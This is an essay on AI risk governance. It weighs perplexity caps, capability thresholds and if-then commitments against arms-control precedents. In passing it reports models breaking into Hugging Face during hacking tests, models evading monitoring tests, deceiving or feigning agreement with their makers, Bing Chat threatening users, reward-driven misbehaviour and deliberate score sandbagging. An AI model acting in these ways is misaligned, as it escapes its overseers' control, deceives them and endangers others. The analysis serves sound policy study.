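First, loss does not measure anything a model learns after pretraining, much of it through reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with scores on AECI, Anthropic's index of general capability. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists the figures.

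| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit on loss at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) also draws this perverse result from Kaplan's figures. Anthropic's models show the same pattern on a smaller scale, since Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's pretraining barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A limit on loss would therefore have restrained little for most of the period in which companies wrote their first safety frameworks.

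The second drawback is that a developer can make the number worse without making the model weaker. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an absurd but clear example: a model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite perplexity on any text containing one, but could still be extremely capable. Auditors would catch that trick, but perhaps not a subtler one, such as an unusual choice of training text.

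Kaplan's third objection is that companies that can't improve pretraining under the limit will put more effort into reinforcement learning, and "that may be a more dangerous path". Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for this stage, and it has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. A model rewarded for the wrong thing can learn to pursue it, so the limit could make alignment harder even though it is meant to allow more time for it.

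Before Kaplan replied, Pachocki had already conceded part of his objection, acknowledging that perplexity leaves out advances beyond pretraining and proposing limits based on "perplexity and other measurements". The Rupture Brief reported that three days after Kaplan's reply, MIT Technology Review published an interview in which Pachocki again insisted on an agreed stopping point. The two scientists are therefore closer than the exchange suggests, and the open question is what to measure besides perplexity.

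Kaplan wants to add measures of general ability after training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These are better targets, but they have the difficulties that made perplexity attractive by comparison. Models reach the top of benchmarks, which then can't measure further progress. A model skilled at evading monitors may also evade the test for that skill, and Anthropic has found research acceleration very hard to define.

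### How much a limit would slow things down

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov tried to estimate how much progress would continue under a limit. Among open-weight reasoning models whose base models had the same perplexity, scores on a general capability index rose 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the result carries over to the leading companies, a limit could slow progress by about half at most. Ivanov was unsure that it would carry over, particularly if a limit left later training as the main way to improve models.

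Halving the pace would still help a lot. If time horizons also grew only 52% as fast, their doubling time would rise from 3.6 months to about seven. A company that needs nine months to test and respond could then set its trigger at about 41% of the dangerous level instead of 18%.

Larsen and colleagues favour a limit overall, though they prefer other ways of pacing AI progress. They worry mainly that companies could keep inventing better training methods while the limit held, then use them all when it was lifted or when one company broke it. In the worst case, after a year's delay, progress at the recent rate would lower loss by about 0.156 all at once, which is the difference between GPT-4 and the model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. They would therefore restrict research on pretraining methods too. That would reduce the danger of a sudden jump, but inspectors would find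 it far harder to check what researchers are thinking about than to check a finished model's score.

### Nobody knows the dangerous value

A developer can measure loss before any hazard appears, but can't tell from the number alone which losses are dangerous. Pachocki expects important new abilities at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70 and wrote of them, "I don't know what those capabilities will be". Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of AI development, as saying that "not one soul" had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. OpenAI could connect a loss of 0.76 with mathematics only after a model had done the mathematics.

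The lowest possible loss may also be unknown, though it is above zero because some of any text is unpredictable. On OpenAI's code, going from 0.76 to 0.70 would cover a quarter of the remaining distance if the lowest possible loss were 0.52, but three fifths if it were 0.66. The scale also does not show how a model compares with people, although Altman and Brockman want to limit AI relative to human ability.

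A limit can be tied to readiness instead of a known dangerous value. Developers would stop roughly where they are until their monitoring reached an agreed standard. Larsen and colleagues analysed a version in which companies would train no models with lower perplexity for at least a few months. They were not very concerned that the dangerous value was unknown, because they thought that safeguards were already inadequate and progress should slow now. Anyone who accepts that premise needs only the current value to set the limit. A government that doubts it will want a reason to allow a value of 0.76 but not 0.74, and the loss curve doesn't provide one.

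Even a limit set at today's level would not stop the dangers from growing, because developers could keep adding abilities to the same base model through later training. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that existing base models are good enough to become superhuman AI researchers this way.

### What rivals would have to check

The companies' published numbers are not yet comparable enough to set a common limit. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic test on different data in different units, so readers can compare only the shapes of their curves. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, adds that Anthropic's models split words into many more tokens than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models each give the next word a probability of 0.25. If the first treats the word as one token, its perplexity per token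 is 4. If the second splits it into two tokens and gives each a probability of 0.5, its perplexity per token is 2, even though it predicted the word no better.

Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove most of that difference. The companies would also need a shared test text, which an outside body would have to keep secret so that nobody could train on it. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could produce such a text fairly easily.

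It would be harder to establish that a company had submitted its best model and hadn't deliberately lowered its score. Larsen and colleagues would have auditors read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to bring out hidden ability. The embedded evaluators that Amodei promised, and that Kaplan also discussed, could do some of this work. But they would need to see every large training run and account for the company's computing power, because one secret run could defeat the agreement. Anthropic warned in June that training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos, and that whoever continued while others paused could take the lead.

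Evaluators inside American companies could not check a developer in China, so a limit confined to democratic countries would also depend on how close competitors elsewhere were. Somebody would have to decide whether a suspicious score came from cheating and whether the agreed safeguards were good enough to lift the limit. Anthropic considers an adjudicator essential to any credible pause. Pachocki's essay did not specify one, and Altman and Brockman's essay did not name an outside verifier.

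## Do the triggers come too late? The cases compared

A common limit on perplexity would add to the few rules that people have made, or tried to make, for dangers they could not yet measure. Some critics think such rules take effect too late to protect anyone, while others think they restrict useful work because of dangers that may never arrive. The cases give some support to both views.

| Case | Fixed in advance | What people measured | What set off the response | Did safeguards come before the hazard? |
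|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novichok nerve agents | A ban on any poison held as a weapon, with lists for inspectors | Published science and states' own declarations | The Salisbury poisoning | The ban did, but the listing did not |
| Biological weapons | A ban by purpose | Nothing on a regular basis | The treaty has no trigger | The ban did, but the treaty still has no scientific body |
| Blinding lasers | Nothing until the 1995 protocol | The strength of beams and the damage to eyes | Two weapons close to mass production | Yes, narrowly |
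| Mirror bacteria | Nothing binding | Immune responses to single mirror molecules | The scientists' warning of 2024 | Undecided, since nobody has made one |
| AI help with known biological weapons | A threshold and a set of safeguards | Question tests and written trials | Anthropic could not rule out the danger | Probably, apart from a gap in the filters |
| AI hacking at OpenAI | Two thresholds, but no safeguards for the higher one | Hacking exercises | Break-ins during tests, and a test result | Yes for released models, no for OpenAI's own tests |
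| Automated AI research at Anthropic | A threshold at twice the normal pace of progress | Benchmark scores and staff surveys | A forecast | Nobody can tell yet |
| European and American AI laws | A duty to write plans | Training compute | A model's size | The plans mostly did, but the EU's powers came after the break-ins |

### Where the dates allow a check

A trigger is early enough only if the interval between tests plus the response time is shorter than the warning time. By this measure, there was more than enough time to list the Novichok agents. The OPCW's scientists took up the matter seven years before the attack, and changing the lists took 20 months once a state had asked. The listing came late because no state asked for it before the attack.

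The protocol on blinding lasers took about twelve years, from the Swedish and Swiss proposal of 1986 to its entry into force in 1998. If a treaty on mirror bacteria took as long, counting from the warning of December 2024, it would enter into force at the end of 2036, two years after the earliest date the scientists thought anybody could make such bacteria. If the capability is thirty years away, the treaty would enter into force almost two decades before the capability existed.

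Anthropic had its biology safeguards running on the day it released Claude Opus 4, so its response was fast enough however short the warning. OpenAI had about six months between its first model at the High level for hacking and the day it could no longer rule out the Critical level. It tightened its controls on Astra that day but published its general rules for research, internal use and release 103 days later. Its models had broken into Hugging Face before it took either step.

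Anthropic declared its automated research threshold met 118 days after the date by which METR thought a crossing plausible. Nobody can tell whether that was too late without knowing what pace of acceleration is dangerous, and nobody knows that. Lateness also can't be calculated for the biological treaty, which names no indicator, or for the AI laws, which let companies decide what levels are dangerous.

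"Too late" covers three different failures. States ignored a long warning, OpenAI hadn't worked out its response, and Anthropic measured too slowly to know when its plan applied.

### Tests that trail abilities

People who disagree about AI's future still expect models to keep outgrowing their tests. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025) brought together forecasters who expect AI to transform the world within a decade and two computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect its effects to spread slowly. All of them thought it possible that AI would match or beat experts on the leading benchmarks by 2027 or 2028. They disagreed about what that would mean, because Narayanan and Kapoor consider a high score poor evidence that AI can do the real job. If they are right, a trigger based on benchmarks could also fire too early.

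Testers may also fail to draw out everything a model can do. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) notes that many company thresholds don't specify whether the user is a novice or an expert. A company that tests only with novices may underestimate what a skilled attacker could do with the same model. Toner adds in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that somebody might discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in wide use much better at hacking, which no test before release would have caught.

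Companies can partly answer this objection by acting as soon as their tests can no longer rule out the danger, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in biology. But this doesn't help when a test gives a falsely low score, because the company will believe it has ruled out the danger.

### Safeguards slower than the warning

Toner uses "adaptation buffer" to mean the time between the best models gaining a dangerous ability and almost everyone having access to it. Matching a given level of ability gets much cheaper after the first model reaches it. Toner estimates that a task that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a good gaming chip only a couple of years later. During the buffer, hospitals have to repair their software, and health agencies have to stockpile protective equipment and prepare to make vaccines quickly.

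Legislation is even slower. Transformer argued that lawmakers might be too late if they waited for a model to cross a threshold and then took 24 months to pass a law. If time horizons doubled every 3.6 months, they would grow about a hundredfold in those 24 months.

The response time can be shortened, though, as Anthropic did by building safeguards before it knew it would need them. Toner suggests lengthening the buffer too, by forecasting dangerous abilities earlier and keeping the newest models private for a while, but concedes that even this may not prevent a catastrophe if AI moves very fast.

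In theory, slow safeguards should not matter, because an if-then commitment obliges the developer to wait for them. The objection therefore depends on whether companies will wait.

### Thresholds that change as they come near

Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy is the main evidence that triggers won't stay in place. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, gives the fullest comparison of the old and new texts. Under the old policy, if a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher, Anthropic had to make an affirmative case that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. The new policy dropped both the threshold and the requirement. It also stopped covering radiological and nuclear weapons, without giving a reason, and moved protection of model weights against state attackers from Anthropic's own commitments to its recommendations for the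 industry.

Anthropic's promise to pause had been weakening for longer than most people noticed. In 2023 the company reserved the right to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency. Williams and Freund found that the second version of the policy widened this exception to cover cases where a rival had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. In the online debate about *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a defender of if-then commitments recalled generally discussing such escape clauses. A critic replied that a promise to delay "if needed" would be a strange way to express an exception based on other groups' actions. Most people would read the words as the critic does. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz says the third version abandons many commitments, including one not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous.

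Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but warmed to it, because Anthropic had not lowered any existing safeguard and they preferred an honest account of its limits to a promise it would not keep. They also report Anthropic's argument that the old policy gave it a reason not to declare a threshold crossed, since doing so might force a very expensive pause. That is a real problem, but it is a better reason to let someone else make the declaration than to remove the pause.

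A company can also weaken a threshold without rewriting it, by comparing each new model with the AI that already exists. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that shifting baselines can let the total risk rise unnoticed. Suppose each model makes an attack 20% more likely to succeed than the last one did, and the company considers a 20% increase acceptable. After five models, the chance of success is about two and a half times what it was at the start, though each increase was acceptable by the company's standard. Anthropic's threshold for new biological weapons avoids this problem by comparing every model with the best AI of 2023.

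### How much evidence to demand

Many opponents of early rules ask governments to wait for better evidence, without denying that AI could become dangerous. When California's governor vetoed the state's first frontier AI bill in 2024, he called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that a high standard of evidence can stop governments from collecting the evidence they need.

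One reason Casper and colleagues give is that companies control much of the information. When Microsoft's chatbot Bing Chat began threatening users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Another reason is that a record of safe operation can mislead. Engineers neglected warnings before the launch that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, partly because its nine earlier flights had succeeded. Casper and colleagues also compare today's calls for evidence with those of industries that wanted to avoid regulation. They quote a cancer doctor who told Congress in 1965 to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence".

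The tobacco comparison is less convincing than the other two points. By 1965 researchers had linked smoking to cancer, and the industry was disputing an existing result. By contrast, the best published laboratory trial of AI and biology found no significant uplift from mid-2025 models. A company may have a selfish reason to ask for more evidence even when the existing evidence is weak.

Their most useful contribution is the distinction between substantive and process rules. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, as a ban on an ingredient does in food law, while process rules limit how they do it, as a requirement for nutrition labels does. Casper and colleagues accept that poor understanding can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule. But they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because registering models, reporting incidents and protecting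 whistleblowers improve that understanding. They listed 15 such measures and found that, in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine and the United States one. They would accept training compute as the test for when these rules apply, since a mistake would usually lead only to some unnecessary paperwork.

This part of the dispute has narrowed. In the Asterisk essay, both camps supported independent audits, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. They would still disagree about when a government may hold back a model.

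Transformer noted a similar overlap in the debate. Seventeen researchers who wanted evidence-based policy had proposed a blueprint that matched possible conditions, such as specific model capabilities, to government responses, which is close to an if-then commitment. Transformer therefore asked those who demand evidence to name the finding that would persuade them. The request is fair, because someone who can't name one is asking for an indefinite delay.

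Naming a finding as a trigger may not be enough, however. Some critics suggest that a careful person in 2020 might have written a rule requiring developers to stop if a model appeared to deceive people or to feign agreement with its makers' aims, and to wait until safety researchers agreed on a remedy. Models have since done this or come close, and no general pause followed. These critics conclude that companies should act as though they had promised to do so.

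Conditions written that early might have been poor. A rule to stop when an AI threatened people would have applied to Bing Chat, which could not carry out its threats, and researchers might have learned little from pausing then about the more capable systems that followed. But a company could use "we know more now" to excuse ignoring any condition, so a company that drops one should at least have to explain what it has learned since writing it.

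### The case against acting early

Narayanan and Kapoor make the opposite criticism most fully in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They argue against nonproliferation, meaning policies that limit how many people can obtain powerful AI, such as licences and bans on open-weight models. They expect enforcement to become more intrusive and less effective, because the knowledge needed to build such systems is already widespread and training keeps getting cheaper. If society relied on a few guarded models, a single theft or failed safeguard could also undo the whole defence.

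They doubt that safeguards inside a model can do much about misuse, because a model often lacks the context to recognise it. A request for a persuasive email looks the same whether it is for marketing or phishing. Email filters and secure browsers can stop the attack whoever wrote the message. In biology, they would put the checks where people order materials and synthetic DNA.

Narayanan and Kapoor also object to basing restrictions on speculative risks, which they define as those whose true probability might turn out to be zero. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave an asteroid about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled the question. Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system disastrously acts against its makers' intentions, to be speculative, but they call the risk from biological weapons real. They think numerical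 estimates of AI risk are too poorly grounded to justify limiting people's freedom, because forecasters have neither similar past events nor a precise model to work from.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that the category of speculative risks is incoherent. Narayanan and Kapoor give nuclear war as an example of a non-speculative risk, yet skilled forecasters' estimates of its yearly danger have differed tenfold. The reply also recalls that in early March 2020, some people thought a COVID pandemic too speculative to worry about because the prediction rested on unproven assumptions. The AI Futures Project objects to treating great uncertainty about a danger as proof of safety.

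COVID is a convenient example, as the AI Futures Project partly acknowledges by mentioning the false alarm over Halley's Comet in 1910. The asteroid is a more helpful one. Astronomers kept measuring it rather than ignoring it or launching a mission to deflect it, and they could have planned a response in case the odds of impact rose. A conditional rule treats AI similarly. If further observation can settle whether a risk is real, that is a reason to set a trigger and keep watching, but it may not justify expensive restrictions today.

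In 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor returned to the subject in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They wanted a higher standard of justification for measures that act on predicted harm, restrict people who did not cause it, or bypass the normal lawmaking process. Their main precedent is encryption. The US government once restricted its export and wanted a way to read private messages, but later dropped those restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping. They did not oppose every early measure, and thought voluntary testing before release could give defenders time to prepare.

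Claude Fable 5's overbroad biology filters and the American export-control order against Anthropic provide some evidence for their worry about cost.

### Resilience as an alternative

Narayanan and Kapoor would rather invest in resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. For hacking, this means helping schools, hospitals and power companies find their own weaknesses before attackers do. They point out that automated tools have been finding software flaws for years on a scale no person could match. Anyone could download these tools, yet they came to be used mainly for defence. For biology, resilience means screening DNA orders and tracking dangerous materials, which would also help against attackers who don't use AI.

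*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had made a similar argument, but presented adaptation as a complement to controls on AI. It argued that such controls become less practical as more developers can build advanced systems, so society should also reduce the harm that a given capability does once it has spread.

Resilience has the great advantage of not needing a threshold. A hospital with good backups is safer whether or not anyone has measured a model's hacking ability correctly. But resilience also takes time to build, often a long time. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that it requires legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, which the US federal government has been bad at providing. Restricting a few companies is easier and more politically satisfying.

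The states that waited for the Salisbury poisoning before listing the Novichoks had a similar weakness, because they had no deadline and could easily postpone a good measure. A trigger could set a deadline. For example, if a test showed that the best models could break into hospital networks, a government might have to pay for the repairs within a set time, before weaker versions spread. Toner's proposal works roughly like this, though she does not extend it to AI systems that escape human control, because people have no experience of adapting to that.

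### What the defenders can point to

Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, compares early if-then commitments to the first version of a software product, which a company releases with known faults and then improves. Mature risk management could take decades to develop. Karnofsky thought it unrealistic to stop AI development for that long, and dangerous to let it continue without any rules. He wanted critics to focus less on rigour and more on how often companies revised their policies and whether they resolved the questions they had left open. He disclosed a personal interest, as he is married to Anthropic's president, and he later led the work on the company's 2026 policy.

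Frequent revision can also weaken promises, so the number of revisions proves little. A better check is whether each new version requires more or less of the company in the same circumstances. Anthropic's October 2024 revision required more proof that a model was below a threshold, while its February 2026 revision required less of the company at the highest levels.

Conditional rules won wide agreement. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) cites a METR count of twelve companies' policies, in which nine set capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting a model's release and eight had conditions for halting its development. No comparable group of companies or governments has accepted an immediate limit on AI progress. Some advocates of stricter regulation say the comparison is unfair because researchers who might have campaigned for immediate limits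 designed tests instead. They may be right, but nobody can know what such a campaign would have achieved.

The commitments also changed what companies did. Anthropic intended its policy to be an "internal forcing function" that made safeguards a requirement for launching a model. Its biology filters and OpenAI's decision to slow work on Astra suggest that such rules can have this effect. The laws adopted less of the idea, since none of them ties a specific restriction to a specific test result.

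Rules can be worth having even when people break them. *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology* notes that the Soviet Union violated the Biological Weapons Convention on a large scale, yet hardly any state has recently claimed to have biological weapons, and scientists cannot admit to working on them. It infers that the treaty probably still reduced the weapons' effect on world affairs. A company's policy is weaker in this respect because the company can withdraw a rule instead of breaking it.

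### Which remedy would have helped

A wider margin would have helped OpenAI most, because the company would have had to prepare its Critical safeguards as soon as a model reached High. But a wider margin also causes more false alarms, and it helps only if people use the extra time. The states that had heard of the Novichoks did not use the time they had.

Forecasts help when measurement is slow. An earlier forecast could have led Anthropic to make its declaration in August instead of November, and a public forecast from OpenAI would have given regulators a reason to ask how the company was preparing for its highest tier of hacking capability. But a forecast may not persuade anyone who would rather wait, as most governments did with blinding lasers.

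Requiring proof of safety made the biology safeguards timely, and might have helped with the Novichoks too. The OPCW's scientists declined to assess the agents because they lacked reviewed evidence. If their rules had required them to assume that a credibly described poison was real until somebody showed otherwise, they could have recommended listing the Novichoks in 2012. But this approach is only as reliable as the proof, and OpenAI's safety case for its training rested on an assumption that turned out to be false.

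An outside evaluator with access to Anthropic's systems might have taken less than eleven months to notice that the company's biology filters were off for some contractors. METR did show that a figure given as "less than two" was 1.97. Anthropic has argued that too few established organisations can do such reviews. Williams and Freund answer that a commitment to work with such organisations would encourage more to form.

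Evaluators also need thresholds they can compare. Anterola and colleagues found that OpenAI defines its hacking threshold by what a model can do and Google DeepMind by how much harm it adds, so the same model could cross one and not the other. The paper proposes a common minimum, with a shared way of measuring it, that any company could exceed. For misuse it would base this minimum on expected harm, which for each kind of attack is

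expected harm = *N* × *P* × *h*,

where *N* is the number of attempts in a year, *P* the chance that an attempt succeeds and *h* the harm from each success. AI's contribution is the total with AI minus the total without it, adjusted for how freely people can get the model.

The paper's figures show how hard this is to apply. Anterola and colleagues estimate that cybercrime without AI costs about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. An extra $1 billion a year would be 0.2% of the central figure, far too little to notice in the totals, so regulators would have to trust a model of the attacks. The researchers describe their inputs to such a model as illustrative, and for biology they found the evidence too thin to support any number.

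Automatic legal consequences would deal with inaction and with companies that rewrite their own promises. If a finding by the OPCW's scientists had automatically started the amendment procedure in October 2012, and the procedure had taken the usual 20 months, the new lists would have been in force by June 2014, almost four years before Salisbury. But the scientists made no such finding, so this remedy would have worked only with a lower standard of proof.

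It also gives the company a much stronger incentive to deny that it has crossed a threshold, so someone else would have to decide whether it had. And it can make a poor threshold hard to change. During the debate over California's first bill, Transformer said it was premature to write particular thresholds into law, and Karnofsky notes that every change to a statute means a new political fight. Casper and colleagues suggest the milder consequence of letting courts compare a developer's safety documents with those of its competitors. Legislators could also limit the automatic part to a short hold on release, so that a badly chosen threshold would delay a product by weeks instead of blocking it.
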